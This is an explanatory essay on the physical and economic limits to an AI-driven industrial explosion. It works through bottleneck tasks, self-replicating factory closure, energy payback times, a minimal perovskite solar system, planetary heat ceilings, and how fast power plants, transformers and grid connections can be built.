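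Retraining may be too slow to relieve a shortage of skilled workers. A commenter on the 2026 automation essay *The economy is a graph not a pipeline* notes that a pilot can't become a paediatrician in a day and that changing careers gets harder with age. Skilled repairers also take years to train, though AI could guide a novice through a repair.

The economists' stronger answer is that growth is still slow in their simulations, which already let workers move freely. Moving workers raises the limit on output, but only as fast as machines free them from their current tasks. At σ = 0.3, automating 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year adds about 1.7 / 0.7 = 2.4% a year to what the workers' side of the economy can produce. To add 30% a year, machines would have to take over 21% of the remaining tasks annually, about twelve times the historical rate.

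The blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation to speed up by roughly that much. In a July 2026 reply to Jones, the blogger predicts that robots will match a typical human worker at general labour around 2030 and that growth will be at least 30% by 2040. The elasticity between human tasks would then stop mattering, because the remaining weak links would be inputs such as energy. The blogger also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many kinds of task. That is a good reason not to extend the old trend to office work. There is much less evidence of a break from the trend in manual work, where robots that learn still do little.

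### Aiming innovation at the scarce task

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task together. Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that real inventors would concentrate on the bottleneck, because a better machine earns the most at the scarcest task. For example, if a shortage of electricians were delaying every new factory, a robot that could wire a building would be very valuable.

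Two recent models give this reply some support. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines do every task in the limit, as time goes to infinity, even though tasks can't easily replace each other. This happens because machines' productivity at the next task to be automated keeps pace with their productivity at the tasks they already do. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model, based on a network of innovations, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Neither result implies a date for full automation or explosive growth.

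The historical record weakens the objection. Scarce workers have always been expensive, so inventors have always had a reason to replace them, and the 1.7% a year that Jones and Tonetti measure already reflects that incentive. American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electric power, the combustion engine and the computer. The same incentive would produce faster growth only if AI made research itself more productive. Coey thinks this is plausible, since AI can help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. This has already happened in mathematics, but a new robot hand also has to go through prototypes and wear tests.

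Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model, meaning AI labour that grows with investment and works alongside people on each task. This would keep slow-growing human labour from holding back output, but only if the digital workers could do the scarce tasks. For physical production, that amounts to assuming full automation.

He also suggests, without relying on that assumption, that machines could make people better at the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti only let machines replace people at a task. An apprentice electrician with an AI system looking through a headset camera might do an experienced electrician's work. If so, people's productivity at the remaining tasks could rise much faster than 0.5% a year, which would raise the ceiling on output.

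### Industries that supply mainly each other

*The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, an essay by a manufacturing engineer, describes the economy as a network in which each industry buys from some others but not from all. It argues that a production function, which treats the economy as one process that needs every task, is the wrong picture for an industrial explosion. In a network, a group of industries that mostly supply one another can grow while the rest stand still. Steelworks need ore, electricity and machinery, but they can expand tenfold without ten times as many lawsuits or hospital visits. Factories outgrew farming in the same way during the Industrial Revolution, as farm machinery freed workers for the factories.

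The essay describes a hypothetical automated core of mines, refineries and machine factories. The core's growth would depend on raw materials, the speed of its equipment and the few things it had to buy from outside, such as semiconductors.

One commenter objects that the economy is too tightly connected to split in this way. Almost every product depends on steel, concrete or copper wire, either directly or through about three steps of suppliers at most. A self-contained industrial region in the Australian outback would have to make nearly all of these staples at competitive prices, so it would need to be as large and varied as a big country's economy. The engineer concedes that the 1/(1 − s) limit will hold at first, and would stop applying only once AI could design and tune enough machinery for the core to make what it now buys.

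Binder's calculation partly supports both sides. The fastest-growing economy in it makes almost no consumer goods, but it still needs construction, mining, power, metals and machinery, which make up most of heavy industry.

Economists who emphasize weak links can answer that an expanding core need not make GDP explode, because its products make up a smaller share of GDP as they get cheaper. But a shortage of lawyers would do little to stop the world from making enough houses, vehicles and power plants. Weak links inside the core would limit that output much more, and the production function applies there too.

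The core's designers could remove some of those links by changing the product. The engineer notes that electric car makers already use rigid metal conductors instead of floppy cables for many high-voltage connections, and that refrigerator makers form the insulating foam inside the cabinet, so nobody has to handle flexible sheets of it. Such redesigns take time, but they replace tasks that only people can do with tasks that machines already do well.

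### Land, energy and slow investment

A fully automated economy would still need inputs that it can't easily multiply. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) name land, energy and capital as the inputs most likely to hold it back. They give about even odds that widespread automation and then explosive growth (defined as more than 30% a year) will occur by the end of this century. They complain that people who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow.

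Their main model is

Y = A × K^β,

where A is the level of technology and K is everything that investment can increase, including AI workers. If β = 1, doubling K doubles output. A fixed input such as land makes β smaller, because the new machines have to share it. Growth can still accelerate if research improves technology fast enough to make up the difference. Using an estimate of how much research has raised productivity in the United States, Erdil and Besiroglu find that β only has to exceed 0.68. In other words, doubling all the machines and AI workers would have to raise output by just 60%.

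This is reassuring about land only if producers can keep finding ways to use less of it. A constant β implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one between the fixed input and everything else, so land can slow growth but never caps output at a given level of technology. If σ is below one, β falls as the fixed input gets scarcer and eventually drops below 0.68. For some inputs, an elasticity of one seems reasonable: factories can build upwards and solar panels can stand in deserts. For others, such as particular metals, the elasticity depends on what engineers can use instead.

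Capital is a different sort of limit because investment can increase it, though not instantly. In a second model, with no technical progress, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs $15,000 and the economy saves about 20% of its output. The $15,000 covers computing and electricity but not a robot body. If each worker also needed one of Binder's $30,000 robots, the required saving rate would rise to about 43%. That is high, but China has saved more.

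They then let investment turn into working capital gradually and find that this lowers growth only a little, even when the delay lasts for years. How much it lowers growth depends on the speed of the economy. If new capital arrives after an average delay of D years, growth that would otherwise run at g₀ falls to the rate g that solves

g × (1 + gD) = g₀.

With a one-year delay, growth of 3% barely changes, while growth of 30% falls to 24%. A yearly doubling (69% growth) falls to 47%, and the doubling time lengthens to about 18 months. Slow construction would therefore not prevent explosive growth by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, but it would substantially reduce the faster rates that Binder calculates.

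### Missing parts and closure

Engineers who study self-replicating factories use the term closure for the share of a factory's parts and materials that it can make itself. A factory with 95% closure still has to wait for the other 5% to come from outside before it can finish a copy of itself.

A task that only people can do caps output because the number of people hardly changes, though workers freed from other jobs can raise the cap by moving to that task. A shortage of a part limits only how fast output grows, because suppliers can add capacity. Extra workers may not help, since a supplier that lacks specialised machines can't use them. But buyers can stockpile parts in advance, which they can't do with services such as an electrician's visits.

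Suppose an automated core doubles its output every year and buys 5% of its parts from ordinary factories. At first those factories can make ten times as many parts as it needs, and their capacity grows by 5% a year. After about three and a half years the core needs everything they can make, and from then on it too can grow by only 5% a year. If the core made 99.5% of its parts itself, it would need a tenth as many from outside, and the slowdown would come about three and a half years later. To avoid the slowdown entirely, it would have to make all its own parts or have suppliers that grow as fast as it does.

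Closure also depends on what one counts. A core that made 99% of its equipment by weight could still be buying all its computer chips and robot gearboxes, and the rest of its equipment would be useless without them.

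## Energy payback time as a limit on growth

An automated core that made all its own parts would still need energy for every step, from crushing ore to running robots. It could build more power plants, but that takes energy too. The energy payback time of a power plant, a solar panel or a whole grid is how long it must run to produce the energy used to build it. An economy's growth rate can't stay above one divided by that time.

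### Deriving the limit

Take a solar panel that needs 100 megajoules (MJ) to make from raw materials and yields 10 MJ a day. Its payback time is 100 / 10 = 10 days. An economy with N of these panels produces 10N MJ a day. If it spends all of that on new panels, it makes N/10 of them a day, so the number of panels grows at

g = (N/10) / N = 0.1 a day,

which is one divided by the payback time. The number of panels doubles in 0.69 × 10 = 6.9 days. Doubling takes less time than payback because each new panel adds to the energy supply as soon as it is running.

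This is an upper limit, since an economy also needs energy for other things. If a share s of its energy goes into expanding the energy supply and the payback time is T, the supply grows at s/T. Turned round, growth at rate g takes a share

s = g × T.

If the energy payback time is one year, growing 3% a year takes 3% of all energy, while doubling every year takes 69%. Doubling every year is impossible if the payback time is longer than 1.44 years.

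Energy researchers studied this limit long before anyone applied it to robots. In *Thermodynamic limitations to nuclear energy deployment as a greenhouse gas mitigation technology* (2008), Pearce calculated that nuclear output would have to grow by 10.5% a year from 2010 to 2050 to replace fossil fuels and meet new demand. He called the result "cannibalistic" because existing reactors would have to supply the energy to build new ones. If a reactor took three years to produce the energy used to build it, for example, that growth would use about 30% of the reactors' output. *A Net Energy-based Analysis for a Climate-constrained Sustainable Energy Transition* (2015) applies the same share to renewable energy and concludes that the rate of investment would have to rise more than tenfold within three decades.

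### Financial payback and energy return

Financial payback, such as the six weeks for Binder's $30,000 robot, depends on wages and prices. Energy payback depends on materials and engineering, so a change in prices alone doesn't affect it.

*Rethinking Growth* (2025) defines energy return on investment as the energy a source produces relative to the energy used to create it. For equipment that needs little energy to run, this is roughly its lifetime divided by its payback time. A silicon panel with a payback time of one year and a lifetime of 25 years returns 25 times the energy used to make it. A plastic film with a payback time of ten days and a lifetime of 100 days returns only ten times, but it could support growth about 36 times as fast. Durability matters most once the energy supply has stopped growing and equipment only needs to be replaced.

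### Payback times by industry

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates a payback time for every industry, which is how long the industry's capital stock takes to make the amount of its product needed to replace that stock, both directly and through suppliers. For steel, that amount includes the steel in the mill, in the machines that built the mill, and so on. Each industry's payback time limits the whole economy's growth in the same way as a solar panel's energy payback time.

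The table compares today's technology with an all-electric economy that runs on large solar farms. In both cases, robots do the work, equipment runs day and night, and Binder has removed the costs of employing people.

| Industry | Payback today (years) | Growth limit (per year) | Payback with solar (years) | Growth limit (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.11 | 9.0 | 0.01 | 89 |
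| Electric power generation | 0.08 | 12.3 | 1.57 | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 0.08 | 12.6 | 0.08 | 12.6 |
| Machine shops | 0.05 | 19.1 | 0.05 | 18.9 |
| Iron and steel | 0.05 | 20.1 | 0.05 | 19.0 |
| Material-handling equipment | 0.05 | 21.9 | 0.05 | 21.9 |
| Computing | 0.03 | 35.8 | 0.03 | 35.6 |
| Whole economy | – | 1.15 | – | 0.48 |

With today's technology, the overall growth limit is 1.15 a year, far below what any single industry would allow, because each industry also has to supply all the others. In the solar economy, power generation alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, and the needs of other industries lower that to 0.48, a doubling time of 17 months.

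Power generation's payback time rises from one month to 19 partly because the calculation counts only electricity. Today, much of the energy used to build a power plant comes from fuel burned in furnaces and lorries, so it is left out, whereas in an all-electric economy all of it would be counted. Binder also compares his results with engineering studies of particular energy sources, which put payback at around a year for today's methods.

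The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates growth if a single technology supplied the whole grid. It uses US government projections of equipment costs and still includes labor costs. Electric motors waste less energy than engines, so Binder assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, which raises electricity demand by 42%. The table gives annual growth rates, with doubling times in months in brackets.

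| Power source | Growth at 2023 costs | At 2030 costs | At 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 (14) | 0.68 (12) | 0.74 (11) |
| Wind | 0.57 (15) | 0.65 (13) | 0.67 (12) |
| Nuclear | 0.48 (17) | 0.50 (17) | 0.51 (16) |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 (22) | 0.45 (18) | 0.49 (17) |

The comparable rate with fossil fuels is 0.79. Solar power with batteries at 2023 costs gives a doubling time of 22 months, which is consistent with Binder's later article, which says an electrified economy would double in closer to two years than one. Even 22 months is optimistic, because it assumes four hours of storage, which won't last a night.

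The two calculations are not fully consistent. The fourth part removes the costs of employing people, which should speed growth up, but its solar economy grows at 0.48, while the first part's solar economy without storage grows at 0.61 or more. Binder must have modelled solar power differently in the two, so neither figure is exact. Both still imply that giving up fossil fuels with present equipment would slow an industrial explosion considerably.

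### The minimum energy for making materials

Shortening the payback time requires equipment that takes less energy to build. One way is to use less energy to make each kilogram of material, but thermodynamics sets a minimum. Iron ore, for example, is mostly iron bound to oxygen, and no process can separate them with less than a certain amount of energy. Chemists calculate this minimum from the Gibbs free energy, which gives the least work a chemical change requires. For most materials, it is a few megajoules to a few tens of megajoules per kilogram.

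The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Using less energy usually requires extra equipment, such as more stages of heat recovery, which also takes energy to build. Titanium producers use far more than the minimum, but every attempt to replace their process has failed.

For some metals, other steps take more energy than the chemistry. Turning copper sulphide ore into copper can in theory release energy, because oxidising the sulphur gives off more than extracting the metal requires. But miners have to process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and crushing it takes far more energy than the chemistry does.

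Better processes might cut the energy needed to make a kilogram of solar panel by a factor of two or three, but making panels lighter could save much more. Most of the mass of a silicon panel is there to keep it working outdoors for decades. Such a long life is of little use in an economy that will have many times as many panels in a year or two.

### A minimal solar system

With help from Claude, Binder designed a solar power system to copy itself as fast as possible. He chose solar because fossil fuels are finite and warm the climate, while nuclear plants are large and slow to build. Each component needs to last only one year.

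The panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over soil. Robots would unroll it and staple it to the ground. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Two layers of perovskite, a class of crystals that absorb light strongly, turn sunlight into electricity. Each layer is half a micrometre thick, and most of the remaining mass is plastic and staples.

At a sunny site, a square metre receives an average of 200 watts over day and night. The film converts 25% of that, and dust, heat and wiring losses take a fifth of the result, which leaves 40 watts. Making the film takes 4.08 MJ per square metre, so it pays back in

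4,080,000 joules / 40 watts = 102,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

The rest of the system takes much longer to pay back. Cables and converters collect the power, and aluminium lines on steel towers carry it to the factories. To supply power at night, Binder uses iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron oxide into iron and release it when the iron rusts again. They lose almost half the energy put into them, but their main ingredient is cheap iron ore.

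| Distance to the factories | Payback without storage (days) | Payback with storage (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 100 km | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 500 km | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 | 10.4 |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 | 28.4 |

Over long distances, adding batteries shortens the payback time. A line without storage must carry the midday peak and is idle at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much metal as a line carrying the same energy steadily. At 1,000 km, cables, converters and lines account for almost two-thirds of the energy needed to build the system, and the film for about a sixth.

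If every material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy to make, the energy payback time would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4. Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously, but he considers a payback time of roughly ten days fairly robust because the energy is spread over many different parts.

### From a 10-day payback to a 16-day doubling

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double every 7.2 days if factories took no energy to build. In a slow-growing economy, building factories takes a tiny share of the energy used to make goods, because a smelter lasts for decades and makes a huge amount of metal. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, most smelters are only a few weeks old and have made little metal, so each kilogram accounts for a much larger share of the energy used to build the smelter.

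Binder adds this cost for 36 industrial processes. For each one, he estimates how long a plant must run before the energy embodied in its product equals the energy that went into building the plant. An aluminium smelting cell takes 16 days. At growth rate g, the total payback time for the 1,000 km system with storage becomes

T = 10.4 + 154g,

with T in days and g per day. The number 154 sums up the factories' contribution, which grows with g because faster growth means younger factories. Since growth can't exceed 1/T, the limit is the rate at which g × T = 1:

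10.4g + 154g² = 1.

The solution is g ≈ 0.054 a day. Factories therefore raise the payback time to nearly 19 days and the doubling time to 13.

Delays lengthen the doubling time further. Binder estimates that most plants would take two to three weeks to build, and the hottest up to five because their linings crack if heated too fast. Energy spent on an unfinished plant could have gone into equipment that was already producing. At the final growth rate, each unit of energy spent three weeks before a plant opens therefore counts as about 2.5 units spent on opening day. With these delays and a day or two for processing materials, the growth rate falls to 16 per year and the system doubles every 16 days.

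Claude also estimated each plant's weight and construction time, and most of the plants are lighter than today's. Binder therefore repeated the calculation with as much capital as American industry uses today. The doubling time before delays rose from 13 days to 32, still far shorter than the 17 months in his table of industries.

### Weak points in the design

Nobody has mass-produced the perovskite cells or run them outdoors for a year on a film this thin. Record cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but moisture and heat damage perovskites. If the cells produced half as much power, the system would need twice the film, but its payback time would rise only from 10.4 days to about 12. A short life would be tolerable too, because in a system that doubles every 16 days, very few panels are more than three months old. The design fails only if no thin cell survives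 for even a few months, in which case engineers would have to use something like today's silicon panels, with a payback time of about a year.

The batteries also rely on a catalyst that would have to work for a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Binder's fallback is a simpler catalyst that would lower the share of energy recovered from about 55% to 50%.

Cloudy weeks are a more serious problem, since the batteries hold only about half a day's output. Each megajoule of storage capacity takes 3.8 MJ to build, so every extra day of storage adds about 3.8 days to the payback time. A week's worth would raise the payback time from 10 days to roughly 36, not counting the factories. Putting the panels in deserts, or shutting down some factories in bad weather, would probably take less energy than building that much storage.

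Wind, hail and blown sand could tear the film, which is thinner than a sheet of paper in places and held down by staples. Even if storms destroyed a tenth of the film every month, replacing it would take less than 1% of the system's energy output. Losing a whole region's power in one storm would be much worse, and Binder's payback times don't account for such interruptions.

The biggest doubt is whether the rest of the economy could keep up. Binder says vehicles, robots and chips need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing than power does, and that their limits are harder to work out from basic physics. By his figures, for example, a factory for silicon power switches has to run for 151 days to match the energy that went into building it, almost ten times as long as an aluminium smelting cell. Forethought's doubling time for robots, about a year, is also far longer than 16 days.

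Binder also tested what would happen if energy were free but other industries kept their present methods. The growth limit rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling time of five and a half months. His minimal solar power system could therefore offset the slowdown from giving up fossil fuels, but it would not by itself make the whole economy double in weeks.

### Ceilings from sunlight and waste heat

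However quickly an energy supply can copy itself, the land available for panels is limited. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the world's present energy demand at 633 exajoules a year, an average of 20 terawatts (TW). At 40 watts per square metre, Binder's film would produce about 6,000 TW if it covered all the land on Earth. The number of doublings between the two is

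log₂(6,000 / 20) = log₂(300) ≈ 8.2.

Eight doublings would raise energy use from 20 TW to 5,120 TW, and a ninth would need more land than there is. Energy use would reach this limit in about eight years if it doubled every year, or in a little over four months if it doubled every 16 days. The true limit is lower, because storage and transmission lose some of the power, much of the land is less sunny, and people need land for other things.

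Capturing all the sunlight that strikes the planet, oceans included, would allow about 13 doublings of energy use. Nuclear fusion has enough fuel to go further, since the seas hold an enormous amount of deuterium, the form of hydrogen it would burn. Heat would still limit growth, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat that the Earth has to radiate into space. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that heat from sources other than sunlight would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water once energy demand had grown about 22,000-fold, or 14.4 doublings. At growth of 15% a year, roughly the recent rate for AI's electricity demand, that would take 67 years.

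Waste heat would do serious damage long before that. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the Earth would have to warm by roughly 1°C to shed about 1.6% more heat. It absorbs about 3.8 million exajoules of sunlight a year, and 1.6% of that is about 95 times today's energy use. If the growth came from fusion, fission or fossil fuels, waste heat would therefore warm the planet by 1°C after energy use had doubled 6.6 times, and probably sooner, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. Solar power could grow further before causing the same warming, because most of the sunlight that panels collect would have warmed the ground anyway, although dark panels on pale desert sand absorb more than the sand did.

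Both ceilings allow the tenfold rise in output that would make ordinary goods abundant. If energy use rose in proportion, it would reach 200 TW after 3.3 doublings. Binder's film could supply that from about 5 million square kilometres of sunny land, a little over half the area of the Sahara, not counting losses in storage and transmission.

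## How fast power plants and grids are built

A silicon solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, so solar power could double in about eight months if all of it went into making more panels. World electricity output is on course to double in about 20 years. Little of that gap is due to physical limits. Today's customers don't want twice as much power next year, and if they did, they would have to wait for equipment, permits and grid connections.

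### Current growth in electricity

The world and Chinese figures below are for electricity consumption, which tracks output closely because grids store little power. They come from *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, a forecast by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The American figures are for output and come from the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026).

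| | Year | Yearly growth | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2025 | 3.0% | 23 years |
| World | 2026 (forecast) | 3.6% | 20 years |
| World | 2027 (forecast) | 3.8% | 19 years |
| China | 2025 | 5.2% | 14 years |
| China | 2026 (forecast) | 5.5% | 13 years |
| United States | 2025 | 2.7% | 26 years |
| United States | 2026 (forecast) | 2.6% | 27 years |
| United States | 2027 (forecast) | 1.2% | 57 years |

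World electricity output rose by 849 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2025, according to the think tank Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026). The total was about 31,700 TWh, so doubling it within a year would take an increase 37 times as large.

These growth rates don't show how fast the industry could build, because utilities build only what they expect to sell. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, citing an earlier IEA study, reports that electricity demand in rich countries hardly grew for nearly 15 years. Equipment makers therefore had little reason to expand. Data centres have helped to end the lull. They used 788 TWh in 2025, up 130 TWh from the year before, according to figures in Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. At that percentage growth rate,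 their consumption would double in under four years.

### From site to grid connection

A power plant developer has to find a site, get permits, order equipment, build the plant and connect it to the grid. Some of these steps overlap, so the times below can't just be added together to get the total.

**Site and permits.** Permits can take from a few months to more than a decade. In 2025, officials in Memphis, Tennessee, took about six months to approve 15 gas turbines for a data centre. The developers of SunZia, a power line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied for federal permission in 2008 and began full construction only in 2023. Reviews, objections and changes of route, rather than engineering, caused most of that delay.

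**Gas turbines.** GE Vernova (2026), a leading American manufacturer, had orders and reservations for 122 gigawatts (GW) of gas turbines at the end of September 2026, up from 116 GW three months earlier. In July it was already taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, puts the company's capacity at 20 GW a year, with a plan to reach 30 GW in 2030. The backlog would take about six years to build at the present rate, or four at the planned rate. Siemens Energy has a backlog of 69 GW and a wait of about three years.

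The immediate cause is a shortage of factories, but manufacturers are also wary of building too many. An analyst cited by Jaffe expects GE Vernova to complete its expansion only if more orders arrive. Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity from the 2024 level, but its finance chief said this did not mean it was immediately seeking twice as many orders. Their caution may be justified. *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (Martucci, 2026) reports that GE Vernova's chief executive told investors in October that new orders and reservations had slowed. A turbine factory lasts for decades, so its owner could lose a lot of money if the boom is short.

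Transformers raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission and lower it again for customers. The average wait for one rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times*. By mid-2025, the wait for the large units that connect power plants to the grid was 144 weeks, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey reported by Power Magazine.

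More recent figures differ. pv magazine (2026) cites analysts at the consultancy PwC who put the longest waits at four years, while Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than one year for most units and more than two for the largest. Both can be right, since PwC's figure is a maximum and Rystad's are minimums. The main cause of the long waits is a lack of factory capacity, made worse by shortages of raw materials. The 50-week wait in 2021 shows that making a transformer doesn't itself take two or three years.

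A utility in the German town of Heidenheim ordered three wind turbines from GE Vernova in autumn 2026. The manufacturer plans to start delivering them about nine months later, in August 2027. Building work should then take about four months, with the turbines running in December. A large solar farm typically takes about a year to build, and a gas plant takes two or three years.

Nuclear reactors take much longer. China typically builds one in five or six years. Work on two reactors at Vogtle, in the US state of Georgia, began in 2013, and they entered service in 2023 and 2024. China's times are a rough guide to how long the work takes with present methods, since crews have to pour concrete, weld and test in sequence. Vogtle's extra years came largely from an unfinished design, inexperienced suppliers and work that crews had to redo. The IEA expects nuclear output to grow slowly in 2026, partly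 because of reactor delays.

**Grid connection.** Before a plant can connect, the grid operator studies whether its power would overload any lines and who should pay for upgrades. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) tracks US projects in the queue for these studies. US plants that started operating in the first half of 2026 had entered the queue a median of 4.8 years earlier, down from 5.5, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). That time includes construction and any delay in getting financing.

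Much of the delay in connecting plants to the grid is procedural. Seel (2025) explains in *Queued Up*, a talk on the laboratory's data, that the process dates from 2003, when developers proposed fewer and larger plants. Developers also request connections for projects they may never build, and when they withdraw one, the grid operator may have to recalculate the costs for the projects behind it in the queue. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW of requests in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. But some of the delay is physical, because a plant may need a power line that does not exist yet.

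Even with faster studies, turbine supply would limit how quickly gas plants could be built. American grid-connection queues now contain 305 GW of gas plants, more than eight years of the combined turbine output of GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, and both companies also supply customers in other countries.

A factory or data centre also needs a grid connection to draw power. Its utility may have to build a substation and new lines, which requires more transformers. The Arizona Daily Star reported in September 2026 that Texas had paused new grid connections for data centres.

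### What long lead times mean for fast growth

A long lead time doesn't rule out fast growth, but it forces developers to start far more projects than they have finished. If capacity doubles every D years and each project takes L years, capacity will be 2^(L/D) times its present size by the time a project begun today is complete. Everything beyond the present capacity must already be under way, so

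projects under way / existing capacity = 2^(L/D) − 1.

The table applies this formula to an economy that doubles its power supply every year, using today's lead times.

| Project | Lead time (years) | Capacity under way for each unit in use | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wind farm, from order to operation | 1.1 | 1.1 | Making and erecting the turbines |
| Large transformer for a US power plant | 2.8 | 6 | Too few factories |
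| Siemens Energy gas turbine | 3 | 7 | Too few factories |
| US power plant, from joining the queue | 4.8 | 27 | Procedure and missing lines |
| Chinese reactor | 6 | 63 | The construction work |
| Vogtle reactors | 10 | about 1,000 | Inexperience and repeated work |

Projects waiting for a permit or a turbine use little steel or labour, so an economy could have 27 times its existing capacity in the queue and still have most of both available for other uses. Reactors under construction use much more, and an economy with 63 half-built reactors for each working one would have almost nothing left for anything else. To double capacity every year, it would have to rely on plants that take about a year or less to build.

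### China and the United States

The same physics applies in China and the United States, so differences in how fast they build must come from industry, policy or demand. Fulghum and colleagues found that China installed 378 GW of solar panels in 2025, more than the 274 GW the United States had installed in its whole history. China also added 119 GW of wind power, about 50% more than in 2024. The EIA expects the United States to add 72 GW of solar and 20 GW of wind over 2026 and 2027 combined. The EIA leaves out rooftop panels and measures solar capacity in a way that gives lower figures, but China is still building several times as fast.

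A shortage of panels can't explain the difference in solar power, because the world's factories can make more panels than developers install. American tariffs make panels more expensive but not scarce. Interconnection.fyi lists 682 GW of solar projects waiting to connect to American grids, which would take about 19 years to build at the rate the EIA expects. Many of those projects will never go ahead, but the length of the queue suggests that permits, grid connections and finance hold back solar power more than equipment does.

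Power lines show most clearly how permits affect building speed. In January 2016, China's state grid company began building a 3,300-kilometre line from Changji in the far west to Guquan in the east, and the line was carrying power by 2019. The SunZia line is about a quarter as long, but its developers spent 15 years on permits before full construction began. A state company that plans lines together with power plants avoids much of that delay, although people along the route have less chance to object.

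Permits matter less for the supply of transformers and turbines. China makes most of its own transformers in factories that expanded along with its grid, while American demand was flat, so manufacturers had no reason to expand. Faster permitting in the United States would therefore lengthen the wait for equipment until the factories caught up, because more projects would be ordering it.

Even in China, total electricity output would take 13 years to double at its current growth rate, but that rate reflects demand more than what China can build. In 2025, its solar output rose by 40%, and its fossil-fuel output fell because clean power grew faster than consumption.

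### The fastest build-outs on record

China has doubled its total electricity output much faster in the past. Output rose from about 1,650 TWh in 2002 to 3,280 TWh in 2007, doubling in five years, with most of the power coming from coal. Factories were multiplying and bought the power as soon as it was available, as they would in an industrial explosion.

Single technologies have grown faster still. After the oil shock of 1973, France ordered dozens of reactors based on a few standard designs. Each took about six years to build, but France built many at once, so nuclear output rose from 61 TWh in 1980 to 224 TWh in 1985, doubling every 2.7 years. Total electricity output rose by only about a third in that time, because the new reactors mostly replaced oil and coal.

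Chinese solar developers set the record for a short burst in May 2025, when they connected about 93 GW, hurrying to finish before new projects lost their guaranteed prices in June. That pace would exceed 1,100 GW a year, but they could not have kept it up because they had prepared the sites and bought the panels beforehand. Still, the burst shows that construction crews did not limit China's solar growth in an ordinary month.

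### Kramer and Haigh's rule

In 2009, Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh of the oil company Shell proposed in *No quick switch to low-carbon energy*, a paper in *Nature*, that a successful new energy source first grows about tenfold every decade, or 26% a year. Once it supplies around 1% of the world's energy, they wrote, its growth slows to a roughly constant amount each year until it settles at its share of the market.

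The slowdown has an economic cause. Power plants last 25 to 50 years, so in a market that hardly grows, only 2 to 4% of them need replacing each year. An industry that can already build that many has no reason to expand.

Solar power has followed the first half of the rule closely. Its output grew 27% a year, from 256 TWh in 2015 to 2,778 TWh in 2025. Whether it has broken the second half depends partly on how its share of world energy demand is measured. Solar electricity passed 1% of total demand in about 2024 if only the electricity itself is counted. If the measure is instead the fuel that power stations would have burned to make the same electricity, solar passed 1% in about 2019 and has kept growing at nearly the same rate since. In 2025, it grew by 30%, its fastest growth in eight years.

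Solar growth shows signs of becoming linear. New installations rose by only 11% in 2025. The IEA expects solar output to rise by about 600 TWh in both 2026 and 2027, close to the increase in 2025. Annual growth in output would then fall to about 18% in 2027, and the doubling time would lengthen from 2.6 years to about four. The agency has often underestimated solar power, so its two-year forecast is weak evidence that growth is becoming linear.

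The second half of the rule would probably not apply to an industrial explosion, because demand for power would grow as fast as the factories did. The first half is a stronger reason for caution, because solar output took about three years to double even when solar power had almost the whole market left to win.

### Bypassing the queue

A company that can't wait for the grid can generate its own power. Optimists about fast growth expect on-site plants to avoid the queue for a grid connection, batteries to supply solar power at night, and robots to relieve any shortage of workers.

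In 2024, Musk's AI company xAI turned a disused appliance factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days, by its own account. The local grid could supply only about 8 megawatts (MW) at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. By spring 2025, campaigners had counted 35 turbines with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. xAI ran them without an air-pollution permit, arguing that temporary turbines did not need one. In July 2025, the county approved 15 of them.

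On-site generation therefore cut a wait of years to a few months, but the method is hard to repeat on a large scale. xAI only had to move turbines that already existed. The extra electricity that data centres used in 2025 averages 15 GW, about 35 times what the Memphis turbines could produce at full power. Companies that order new turbines join the manufacturers' queue instead of the grid's, and they delay other buyers. Jaffe reports that Siemens Energy's chief executive told investors that data centres and American buyers had taken so much capacity that many other customers had postponed their decisions.

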